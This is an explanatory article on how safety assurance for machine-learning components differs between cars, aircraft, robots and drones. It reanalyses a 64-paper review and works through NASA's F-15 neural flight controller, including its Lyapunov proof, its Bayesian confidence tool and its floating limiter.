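# How safety assurance for machine learning differs between cars, aircraft, robots and drones

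## Learned components, safety evidence and the five families of methods

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a machine is acceptably safe before people depend on it. Engineers have done this for decades with brakes, autopilots and factory robots whose software was written by hand. Many newer machines also contain a learned component, which is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A car may use one to spot pedestrians, and a drone may use one to steer. Engineers still have to verify the system (check that it meets its specification) and validate it (check that the specification fits the real need), which together are called V&V. How they do this varies a good deal between cars, aircraft, robots and drones.

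### Why older software assurance does not fit a trained network

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall and must stop before hitting it. Its brakes slow it at a rate *a* of 1 metre per second every second. Stopping from a speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which is 2 metres at 2 metres per second. In the conventional version, a laser measures the distance *d* to the wall, a wheel sensor measures the speed, and a programmer writes one rule: brake fully once *d* is no more than *v*²/(2*a*) plus half a metre.

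A reviewer can read that rule and match it to a requirement. Approval of aviation software depends on this match. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also relies on inspecting code and measuring how much of it the tests run.

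If a camera replaces the laser, engineers can train a network to estimate the distance from pictures. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a change from deduction, where programmers write the rules, to induction, where training extracts them from examples. No document states which pattern of pixels means "wall at 3 metres", so the labelled pictures serve as the specification. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), that specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. For pictures that fall between the examples, engineers have to trust that similar pictures lead to similar answers.

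*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint on aviation certification, describes the same broken link between requirement and code, but it also attributes the problem to randomness in the output. That explanation is right for systems that sample their answers, as chatbots do, but it describes most networks in vehicles poorly. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that a network can give the same output every time for the same input. Even if the cart's network is perfectly repeatable, a reviewer has nothing to read except a long list of trained numbers.

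Code coverage fails for a related reason. DO-178C uses modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the wall is near and the cart is moving", three tests are enough: near and moving, far and moving, near and standing still. A network has almost no such decisions. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single test can execute nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing.

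Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring coverage of neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. High coverage proved far too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100% while faulty behaviour remained undetected. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that several refined versions of the measure were also poor indicators of how many faults a test set exposes.

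A newer measure, Neural Coverage, uses the spread of neuron outputs and needs no threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that it can fall when testers add tests. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two. The measure's inventors addressed this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

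### Perception, decision and control

Machines that move by themselves usually work in three stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, decision-making picks what to do, and control turns that choice into movements of wheels, rotors or joints. For the cart, these stages are estimating the distance, choosing when to brake and setting how hard to brake.

A learned component can sit at any of these stages. In a car it is often in perception, such as a network that marks pedestrians in camera pictures. An example in decision-making is collision avoidance in crewed aircraft, where researchers train networks to replace the very large table from which ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance system, picks its advice to the pilot. A drone can carry a learned controller that sets its rotor speeds many times a second. Robots often combine these stages, since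 one network may turn camera pictures directly into gripper movements. The National Academies describe an example of learned grasping whose success rate drops drastically when the scene or the shape of the gripper changes.

"Aerospace" here means crewed aircraft, and drones are a separate domain. The distinction matters because the same technology can be used in both domains. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that one collision-avoidance system has a version for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, and another for drones, ACAS Xu.

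Safety depends on the surroundings as much as on the component. Engineers write down an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The cart's ODD might be a dry, lit corridor and speeds up to 2 metres per second, while a car's might be motorways in daylight and good weather. The car then needs a way to detect conditions outside its ODD, such as fog. If it uses a learned camera system for this, that system's errors become a hazard too.

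The closed loop consists of the component, the vehicle and the surroundings. The component's outputs change the vehicle and surroundings, which in turn determine its next inputs. When the cart brakes, for example, the next picture looks different. Suppose its network misreads 1% of pictures and the camera takes 20 a second, so that it misreads one every five seconds on average. These errors do little harm if they occur one at a time as the cart approaches a wall, but if sun glare concentrates them in the last two metres, the cart hits it. Scoring the pictures separately gives the same 1% error rate in both cases.

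The names of the five families below come from the literature review by Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*.

### Test case design

Here engineers look for situations in which the system fails. They can write the situations by hand, follow a coverage rule, or let a program generate them. A coverage rule can quickly require a large number of situations, because six of the cart's operating conditions, such as floor, lighting and load, with ten settings each, give a million combinations.

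Search-based testing chooses test cases more selectively. An optimiser, often a genetic algorithm, simulates a few dozen runs, keeps those in which the cart stopped closest to the wall, mixes and alters their settings, and repeats. After some rounds it may find settings that cause a crash. All this requires a simulator or test track that resembles the real world and a clear rule for what counts as failure.

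A crash found this way is very useful because an engineer can replay it and fix the cause, provided the simulator was right. A search that finds no crash is much weaker evidence. Christensen and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can certify a large input space. We also can't use the crashes to estimate how often the cart would fail in ordinary use, because the optimiser was designed to find failures.

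### Formal methods

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Suppose a small network uses the cart's distance, *d*, and speed, *v*, to control braking, and one of its neurons computes the larger of 0 and 3*v* − 2*d*. For speeds from 1.5 to 2 metres per second and distances from 1 to 1.5 metres, the neuron's lowest possible value is 3 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.5, and its highest is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If any value above 1 triggers full braking, the cart brakes fully for every one of the infinitely many inputs in that range. A verification tool can calculate such bounds layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool can split the set of inputs into smaller parts and calculate bounds for each.

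Combining similar reasoning with the equations of motion gives the reachable set, which is all the states the cart can get into within a given time. If that set never touches the wall, this proves that the closed loop, meaning the controller and cart together, keeps the cart from hitting the wall during that time.

This approach takes a lot of computation. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical ceiling at a few thousand neurons. That figure is best read as a rough guide, because the difficulty also depends on the property being checked and the size of the input region.

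Large vision networks pose a second difficulty, which faster computers would not remove. A proof needs a precise statement of the property to be proved, and nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this picture" as a formula over pixels. Researchers can prove that small changes to pixel values leave a network's answer unchanged, but the National Academies judge such properties highly restrictive and conclude that verification of large networks has to fall back on testing. For the cart, a proof about *d* and *v* is only as reliable as the camera's estimate of *d*.

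### Control theory

Control engineers want to know whether the closed loop settles where it should. The National Academies warn that controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward, can perform very well and still become unstable.

Paint a mark on the floor half a metre before the wall, and let *e* be the cart's distance from it. The controller sets the speed towards the mark to some value *u*(*e*), so *e* changes at the rate −*u*(*e*). Now take the quantity *V* = *e*², which is zero at the mark and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

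d*V*/d*t* = −2*e* · *u*(*e*).

If *e* · *u*(*e*) is positive everywhere except at the mark, *V* keeps falling and the cart closes in on the mark. It cannot roll past, because *V* would have to rise from zero. *V* is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure whose steady decrease proves that a system settles.

The argument holds whether *u* is a textbook formula or a neural network, as long as someone shows that *u* meets the condition over the whole working range. It also needs a trustworthy equation of motion. The equation here assumes that the cart reaches the commanded speed at once, which it will not do on a wet floor. A camera network presents a problem even before the equation of motion, because no compact equation describes how a street scene turns into pixels.

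### Probabilistic methods and the 3/n bound

Statistics give an estimate of how often the system fails, and of how sure anyone can be about it. The simplest case is a series of tests without a single failure. Let *p* be the unknown chance that the cart hits the wall on one run. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set

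(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, 300 runs would all succeed less than one time in twenty. The result is also consistent with a rate of zero. One crash in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

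The calculation depends on three assumptions that are easy to violate. First, the runs must be independent, and 300 runs down one corridor on one afternoon count as fewer than 300 independent runs. Second, the system must stay unchanged, so retraining the network resets the count to zero unless the engineers can argue that the old results still apply. Third, the runs must cover the conditions of real use in the proportions in which they will occur, so runs on dry floors are not evidence about wet ones. Hard cases from a search-based test do not belong in the count because they don't follow those proportions.

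The bound also shows how much testing it takes to rule out rare failures. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give the target for the most critical systems as around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, demonstrating this rate would require three billion hours without failure, which is about 342,000 years for one cart or 342 years for a fleet of a thousand. Testing alone will not provide enough evidence, so the statistics have to be combined with other evidence, or the designers have to arrange the system so that one network's error is not enough to cause an accident.

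### Process guidelines

Guidelines of this kind govern how engineers work, including how they choose training data, who checks the labels, which records they keep and whether testers collect their own data. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviewed each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, adapted them where possible and proposed new requirements for the gaps. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, uses the term "learning assurance" for controlled, documented steps that give confidence in a trained model and its data. It introduced learning assurance because existing methods of development assurance do not cover learning.

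For the cart, such a process might require pictures from every corridor in the ODD and a separate team to test the result. People have to follow the process, and someone independent has to check that they did. It can catch mislabelled pictures and corridors missing from the data, but a team can follow every step and still produce a network that misses a white wall in bright light.

In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA says it will at first accept no learned items at the two highest levels of criticality for aircraft, because experience is limited and ways to meet some of the objectives do not yet exist. In June 2026 it released a further issue for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and operations without a person present. The binding rules are also unfinished. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), EASA published its first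 proposal in November 2025 and had not responded to the comments by September 2026. The industry body EUROCAE released ED-324, a draft process standard for aircraft products with AI, in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

### Run-time assurance and safety cases

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and build protection around it. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted component and hands over to a trusted backup when a switching condition is met. For the cart, this means putting back the laser and the old braking rule and giving them control of the brakes. Borg and colleagues describe one such proposal for cars, the safety cage, in which the complicated driving function needs only ordinary quality management while the much simpler cage meets the strict safety level. This approach is attractive because people can review and prove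 the simple part. It works less well when the danger is hard to recognise. A laser can measure the distance to a wall, but deciding whether a shape at the roadside is about to step out may take another learned component. Some designs add an out-of-distribution monitor, which flags inputs unlike the training data, but these monitors also miss things.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires one. The cart's case would start from the claim that it does not hit the wall in a dry, lit corridor at up to 2 metres per second. Narrower claims would support this one, each with its own evidence: measurements of the brakes, a proof of the braking rule, test results for the camera network, and a fault analysis of the laser. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument,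 for example by asking whether the test pictures included a mirror on the wall. The case also depends on the claim that the training data varied in all the ways that matter, which the National Academies conclude nobody can check before the system goes into service.

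## What a review of 64 papers found about each domain

According to the review by Borg and colleagues, car makers mostly use designed and simulated test cases, while work on flight control and robot motion relies on control theory, formal proof and probability. The review appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2019, and it describes the field as of about 2017.

Borg and colleagues belonged to SMILE, a Swedish project in which a research institute, Volvo and other firms looked for ways to check neural networks in cars. They wanted to know what methods researchers had already proposed and what the car industry found hardest. They did not set out to compare domains, so readers who want a comparison have to work it out from their list of papers.

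### Papers, workshops and a survey

Borg and colleagues found the papers by snowballing, which means following citations from paper to paper instead of querying a database with fixed search terms. This suits a young topic whose researchers do not yet share a vocabulary. They started with 14 papers from exploratory Google Scholar searches. In each round, they searched the reference lists of the papers they had and looked for later papers that cited them. Two people collected candidates and two others checked them. A paper qualified if it described the engineering of a system with machine learning, concerned an autonomous machine, and dealt with V&V or safety analysis. Four rounds brought the total to 64 papers.

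This method tends to bring in whole groups of researchers who cite one another, and it may miss a group that nobody in the collection cites. Borg and colleagues list both this and their choice of seeds as threats to the result. Five of the 14 seeds concern cars, two concern robots and two concern collision avoidance for drones. Another is a 2003 overview of research on checking neural networks for NASA. They included it to reach work from the start of the millennium, which is partly why they found a lot of older aerospace research.

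The researchers also held six workshops with partners from the Swedish car industry, using the example of a camera system that detects animals on the road. The car may hit an animal that the system misses, or be hit from behind if it brakes for one that isn't there. One open question was whether pictures taken from a car can be used to train the system for a truck, whose camera sits higher. The participants favoured large-scale simulation and the safety cage.

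In July and August 2017, 49 practitioners filled in an online questionnaire. Twenty worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace, and most of the others came from the process industry, railways and government or the military. Borg and colleagues recruited them through the project's contacts and LinkedIn groups, so they were not a random sample. Thirty-eight worked in Europe, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

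### Two waves of research

Of the 64 papers, 29 date from 2002 to 2007 and are mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, such as the one NASA flew on an F-15. Another 25 date from 2013 to 2016, and most of those are about cars. Nineteen of the 64 address no particular domain.

Borg and colleagues treated the difference between aircraft and cars as a time lag. Aerospace engineers had struggled with neural networks roughly ten years before the car industry, so car makers could learn from them. One lesson concerns configuration management, which means recording exactly which version of a product a test applies to. For a neural network, that record has to include the training data and the architecture. This advice assumes that methods from aircraft can work for cars, which fits poorly with the idea that each domain needs its own.

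The review sorts the proposed solutions into five new families because neither of the two existing schemes it tried covered the material. It counts eight distinct proposals in formal methods, seven each in control theory and probabilistic methods, five in test case design and four in process guidelines.

The practitioners instead favoured simulated test cases, which 18 of the 49 called extremely promising and another 12 called moderately promising. Probabilistic methods came last. Borg and colleagues concluded that academics had concentrated on formal methods, control theory and probability, whereas industry saw the most promise in simulated test cases. They were comparing academia with industry, so the claim about cars and aircraft goes beyond their conclusion.

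The survey does not support that extra step, because Borg and colleagues did not report the ratings separately for each industry. Automotive respondents could have given all 18 of the top ratings for simulation, or none of them. The preference for simulation was also fairly mild. On a scale from 1 to 5, simulated test cases, formal methods, control theory and process guidelines all had a median rating of 4. Simulated test cases stood out because their most common rating was 5, compared with 4 for formal methods and control theory. Thirteen people did not rate control theory, compared with eight for simulation, so some of them may not have known it.

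### Sorting the solutions by domain

Sorting the papers by domain is a more direct test. Borg and colleagues list the papers in each family, with 34 entries for 31 distinct proposals because several papers can make the same proposal. The table keeps their families and paper numbers, but the domains are not theirs and are based only on the papers' titles. Titles about driving or road signs count as "car", and those about aircraft, flight control or aerospace count as "crewed aircraft", although a few of these could also apply to drones.

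| Family (number of papers) | Car | Crewed aircraft | Robot | Drone | Other or none named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods (8) | 0 | 1 (P53) | 0 | 0 | 7 (P3, P26, P28, P37, P40, P42, P44) |
| Control theory (8) | 1 (P7) | 3 (P20, P47, P57) | 0 | 0 | 4 (P25, P36, P60, P64) |
| Probabilistic methods (9) | 1 (P18) | 3 (P31, P32, P50) | 0 | 0 | 5 (P30, P33, P35, P52, P54) |
| Test case design (5) | 2 (P17, P21) | 0 | 2 (P9, P12) | 1 (P10) | 0 |
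| Process guidelines (4) | 1 (P23) | 2 (P56, P59) | 0 | 0 | 1 (P51) |
| Total (34) | 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 17 |

Half the entries don't help compare the domains. Sixteen titles name no domain, and P3 is about space exploration. A paper can also involve a domain that its title doesn't mention. For example, P37 presents Reluplex, a general tool for verifying neural networks, but its developers tested it on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones.

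Among the papers whose titles name a domain, six of the nine on crewed aircraft use control theory or probability, compared with two of the five on cars. Two of the car papers involve designing test cases, but none of the aircraft papers do.

These numbers are too small to carry much weight. Suppose the two test-design papers had landed at random among the 14 papers on cars and crewed aircraft. The chance that both would be car papers is

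5/14 × 4/13 = 20/182,

or about 11%. A pattern like this would therefore turn up fairly often even if the domain made no difference.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes the papers are independent. Stephen Jacklin is an author of five of the nine aircraft papers (P31, P47, P50, P53 and P56), and R. Broderick wrote two more. The pattern in these papers could reflect the habits of a few people who worked together and cited each other, rather than those of the whole industry.

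The table contradicts the claim for robots and drones, since all three papers that name either one are about test case design. P9 proposes a way to measure how many of the possible situations around a robot the tests have covered. P12 generates difficult surroundings for a simulated robot, and P10 uses a genetic algorithm to search for situations in which a drone's collision-avoidance system fails. However, these papers are also weak evidence about robotics or drones in general, because Borg and colleagues picked all three themselves as seeds and Rob Alexander is an author of each. Without them, the test-design row would contain only the two car papers.

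The seed papers also show how much the review's results depend on labels. Borg and colleagues chose P10 to represent probabilistic approaches but filed it under test case design. They chose P7 to represent robotics, although its title is about automated driving. Counting P7 as a robot paper would give robots their only entry under control theory and leave cars with none.

Formal methods are not clearly associated with any domain. The title of P53, the only aircraft paper in the formal methods row, describes a Bayesian approach, so the paper seems to belong under probability. Moving it there leaves no title under formal methods that names a car, a crewed aircraft, a robot or a drone.

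The link between flight control and control theory is the best-supported part of the claim, and errors in the list may hide some of the evidence for it. The list gives the number P58 to two papers. If all the later numbers should be one higher, P60 and P64 become papers about flight control, and the number of aircraft papers under control theory rises from three to five. The control theory row also omits *Lyapunov Analysis of Neural Network Stability in an Adaptive Flight Control System*, which fits it very well.

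But the link between aircraft and control theory may have more to do with when the papers were written than with aircraft. All nine aircraft papers date from 2000 to 2007, while four of the five car papers date from 2015 or 2016. All five papers on test case design appeared between 2013 and 2016. Researchers in 2005 may have chosen control theory because they worked on aircraft, or because it was the usual approach to neural networks at the time. We would need recent aircraft papers or early car papers to separate the two explanations. The closest to a recent aircraft paper is P10, a 2016 paper on drones that uses search-based testing. P7, a car paper from 2015, uses control theory. Both go against the link, but two papers are too few to settle the question.

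### What later reviews add

Tambon and colleagues reviewed only work from 2015 to 2020, so the decade-long gap between aircraft and cars mostly disappears. Their search was also much broader, returning 13,464 results from seven databases. After removing duplicates, screening the results and scoring the rest for quality, they kept 213 papers and added four found through citations. Their transport search terms covered cars, driving, pilots and aerospace but not robots, so the review offers little evidence about them.

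The 217 papers were sorted by the problem each one addresses, such as robustness to unusual inputs, uncertainty, explainability or verification. Only 14 proposed a way to certify a system directly. This classification does not show which domain prefers which method, but the data used in experiments give some indication. Most experiments used images. The most common datasets were general ones, such as MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits only 28 pixels wide, and many others contained street scenes for driving. Outside computer vision, ACAS Xu appeared most often, especially in work on formal verification.

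That supports part of the claim for the years after 2015, since researchers' favourite example for formal proof was an aviation system, ACAS Xu. Tambon and colleagues say it is popular because it is a concrete application but still simple enough for experiments to finish in an acceptable time. Those are good reasons to pick a benchmark, but they do not show that drone companies use formal proof to justify their products. ACAS Xu is also a single system, so its popularity is weak evidence about learned components elsewhere in aviation.

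For cars, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that assurance has to rely on data. Driving systems increasingly combine several large networks, and developers often take a network that someone else has trained and train it further for their own task. This changes the network, so any proof about the original no longer applies. Engineers could in principle repeat the proof for the finished network, but Ullrich and colleagues do not currently expect formal proofs for systems this complex.

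One proposal for cars is a cycle of exploration, observation and mitigation. Engineers try the system out and watch whether their assumptions hold. If one fails, they either restrict the conditions of use or change the system. The cycle begins in simulation, where a dangerous situation harms nobody, and moves gradually to real roads because no simulator matches reality exactly. Once the car is in use, an out-of-distribution monitor keeps checking for inputs unlike the training data.

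This agrees with the claim about cars, although Ullrich and colleagues rely on monitoring as well as test cases. They selected their literature using their own expertise and a targeted search, so it can't show how common these methods are among car engineers. Their argument is also not very specific to cars. It would apply just as well to a drone that navigates using a large neural network to process camera images, and less well to a small learned controller inside a car.

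Reviews that cover one domain cannot settle how domains differ. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) is another review that covers only automated driving. Its subject, usually shortened to SOTIF, is the danger that remains when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but its designers never considered low sun on a wet road. SOTIF has a separate standard for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 21448, which was still in preparation when Borg and colleagues wrote their review.

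*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares case studies from several domains, including a robot that grasps space debris, industrial automation, a firefighting drone, nuclear inspection and a team of robots for defence. It looks at how autonomous each system is, what people do and what could go wrong. The drone's hazards include mistaking the source of a fire, while the main concern with the industrial robot is that it could get too close to people. The role of machine learning also varies. The drone uses it to interpret camera and thermal images, and in nuclear inspection it is allowed only within the sector's requirements. It is not central to the space, industrial and defence cases, so they provide little evidence about how engineers in those fields would assure a learned component.

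## NASA's neural flight controller on the F-15

In early 2006, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project began flying a neural network that adjusted the controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The project belongs to the first of the review's two waves of research. It is a useful test of the claim about flight control because its engineers had a stability proof and a statistical tool but still had to make the aircraft safe for a pilot to fly.

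### What the network corrected

The project aimed to keep an aircraft controllable after damage. An F-15 has two stabilators, movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch (nose up or down) and in roll. If one jams, pulling the stick back produces only half the usual pitching effect and also rolls the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, measured more roll than pitch in response to that stick movement.

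The control system starts from a reference model, a formula for how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick. It uses a simplified model of the F-15 in reverse to calculate which movements of the control surfaces should produce that response, a step called dynamic inversion. Ordinary feedback corrects the small remaining errors. After damage, the simplified model is badly wrong, and the network adds a correction to the acceleration the system commands.

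Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe three small networks, with six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw (nose left or right). Each network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, such as the pilot's commands and the current errors, so there are only 23 weights in total. A reviewer could easily read that many weights, but they could change 80 times a second.

The network kept learning in flight because nobody can list all the ways an aircraft might break. It responded only to the difference between the intended and actual motion, so it needed no information about what had failed.

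A fixed set of test cases also could not cover the controller, because its weights kept changing. A test result applies only to the weights the network had during the test, and 23 weights with ten possible values each give 10^23 controllers. The weights also depend on how the pilot has been flying. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to compensate for the jammed stabilator, which could change what the network learned. The 3/*n* bound does not apply either, because it is ruled out by the changing weights.

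### A Lyapunov function for a network that learns

Engineers can analyse the learning rule because it stays fixed while the weights change. NASA's controller was based on a design by Rolf Rysdyk and Anthony Calise, who derive the learning rule from a Lyapunov function in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities* (2005).

Let *e* be the tracking error, which is the actual pitch rate minus the wanted one. Feedback reduces it at a rate *k* · *e*. Damage adds an unexpected acceleration *c* · *s*, where *s* is a signal that the computer can measure, such as a pilot command, and *c* is an unknown constant. The network subtracts its own estimate, *w* · *s*. If *z* = *w* − *c* is the error in the weight, then

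d*e*/d*t* = −*k* · *e* + *c* · *s* − *w* · *s* = −*k* · *e* − *z* · *s*.

For the cart, *e*² was enough as a Lyapunov function. Here *e*² can rise while the weight is wrong, so the function has to include the weight error as well:

*V* = *e*² + *z*²/*g*,

where *g* is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. Since *c* is constant, *z* changes at the same rate as *w*, and

d*V*/d*t* = −2*k* · *e*² − 2*e* · *z* · *s* + (2*z*/*g*) · d*w*/d*t*.

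The middle term is a problem because nobody knows *z*, so it could be positive or negative. But the engineers choose the learning rule, and they can choose it to cancel that term:

d*w*/d*t* = *g* · *e* · *s*.

This leaves d*V*/d*t* = −2*k* · *e*², which is never positive. *V* therefore never rises above its starting value, and neither can *e*².

Suppose the aircraft is tracking perfectly when the damage occurs, with *c* = 2, *w* = 0 and *g* = 4. *V* starts at 0 + 2²/4 = 1, so the error never exceeds 1 degree per second. Raising *g* to 16 would halve this limit. But Burken and colleagues warn that learning too fast causes large swings in the network's output, so engineers can't raise *g* freely.

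The proof does not show that the network finds the right weights. *V* stops falling once *e* reaches zero, whatever the value of *z*. The weights can therefore settle on values that suit recent manoeuvres but are wrong for the next one.

Real aircraft also meet gusts and other disturbances. If these add an acceleration *d* that never exceeds *D* in size, then

d*V*/d*t* = −2*k* · *e*² + 2*e* · *d*.

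Now *V* is certain to fall only when the error is larger than *D*/*k*. Below that, *V* can rise, and the weight may slowly drift away. NASA's learning rule therefore included a damping term that pulls the weights back towards zero. In the example, the rule becomes

d*w*/d*t* = *g* · (*e* · *s* − *L* · |*e*| · *w*),

where *L* sets the strength of the damping. This adds −2*L* · |*e*| · *z* · *w* to d*V*/d*t*, which is strongly negative when the weight error is large. With *k* = 2, *D* = 0.2 and *L* = 0.1, *V* can rise only while the tracking error is below 0.15 and the weight error is below about 2.73. The largest value of *V* in that region is 0.15² + 2.73²/4, or about 1.89. Since *V* started at 1, it can never pass 1.89, and the tracking error can never pass √1.89, or about 1.4 degrees per second. The disturbance has loosened the bound from 1 to 1.4, but there is still a bound.

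### Where the assumptions break

The argument assumes that the effect of the damage has a known form, here a constant times a measurable signal. Any part of the effect that no combination of the network's inputs can represent counts as disturbance and loosens the bound. A new failure also changes *c* suddenly, so *V* jumps and the calculation has to start again.

The network's correction moves the control surfaces, which changes the error it is meant to cancel. Rysdyk and Calise also assume that this change is always smaller than the correction that caused it. If a surface has *a* times the effect that the onboard model predicts, the assumption holds for *a* between 0 and 2. A jammed stabilator that halves the pitching effect gives *a* = 0.5, which is acceptable, but the assumption fails if a surface pushes the aircraft the wrong way, because *a* is then negative.

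Disturbances must also have a known maximum size, but that assumption is hard to justify if the controller itself can cause them. Tiwari warns in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* that adaptation can excite motions missing from the model and make the aircraft unstable. Tiwari's example is the 1967 crash of the X-15 rocket plane, which had an adaptive controller but no neural network.

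Finally, the equations assume that the surfaces can deliver whatever the controller commands. When a surface reaches its stop, a larger command has no effect, so the error remains and the weight keeps growing. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the larger simulated failures left the working surfaces closer to their limits, so full-stick rolls were more likely to push them to those limits.

Tiwari also tried to automate this kind of proof. Engineers supply a template for the Lyapunov function, and a program searches for numbers that make it work. If the search succeeds, others can check the resulting function independently. However, Tiwari notes that the automatic tools of the time sometimes could not handle models with even five variables, and the F-15's network alone had 23 weights.

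### The Bayesian confidence tool

The stability proof gives a limit that holds for the whole flight, but it does not show how well the network is performing at a particular moment. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes a program that estimates moment-to-moment performance by calculating an error bar around the network's output.

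The tool treats each weight as a range of plausible values, given the data so far. Suppose a weight is most likely 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its input is 3. The output is then most likely 6, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the right output lies between about 5.4 and 6.6 with 95% probability. For a weighted sum of several inputs, the standard formula for the variance is

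variance = **s**ᵀ **Σ** **s** + *σ*²,

where **s** is the list of inputs, **Σ** describes how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are related, and *σ*² is the noise in the data.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried the tool on NASA's F-15 simulator by simulating a failure of the canards, the small wings in front of the main ones. The error bar was narrow before the failure, widened sharply after it, and narrowed again as the pilot moved the stick and the network adapted. In one of Gupta and Schumann's simulations with a jammed surface, the output oscillated widely and the error bar became very wide. The aircraft was close to its stability limit, so the wide error bar would have been a useful warning.

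Gupta and Schumann intended the tool both for checks before flight and as a monitor during flight, but their results and those of Gupta and colleagues come from simulation. A monitor would also need a rule for what to do when confidence is low. Confidence was lowest just after the failure, when the pilot most needs the correction, so switching the network off then could make things worse. The error bar describes only the network's output, so a narrow one doesn't prove that the aircraft handles well.

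### The floating limiter

The network ran on a single computer with no backup, while the aircraft's ordinary flight controls had four-way redundancy. The engineers worried most about a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a control surface to move as far as it can and stay there. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues explain how they protected the aircraft against this.

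The first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded fixed limits on quantities such as speed, angle and acceleration. In a simulated hardover, it switched the network off at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but the aircraft was already pitching up so fast that it reached about 10.5 g. The pilot had asked that switching off the network change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

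The engineers then added a floating limiter, which puts a moving window around the network's command. Within the window, the command can change as fast as the surfaces can move. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command there and stops the network's learning. If the command stays at the edge for longer than 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft returns to its conventional control system. With the limiter, the same kind of hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

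To test the limiter, the engineers simulated a set of demanding manoeuvres. They repeated each one with a hardover inserted at a different half-second, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They wanted the load on every part of the airframe to stay below 80% of its design limit. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage was well below 80% with the limiter and over 200% of the design limit without it. The limiter was sometimes too sensitive and switched the network off almost as soon as the network engaged.

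This gave the engineers a practical way to test a controller that changes. Instead of trying every possible set of weights, they could test the worst command that any set might send. The F-15 work also complicates the claim that flight control relies on proof and probability. Larson and colleagues mention the Lyapunov proof in a single sentence and give far more space to the limiter and the simulated tests, which are a form of test case design.

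### Flight tests with a jammed stabilator

To simulate the failure, the computers held the left stabilator at a fixed angle. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Without a failure, both pilots gave a 2 for holding position precisely. The table shows their ratings for the same task with the stabilator jammed at different angles from its normal position.

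| Jammed angle | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
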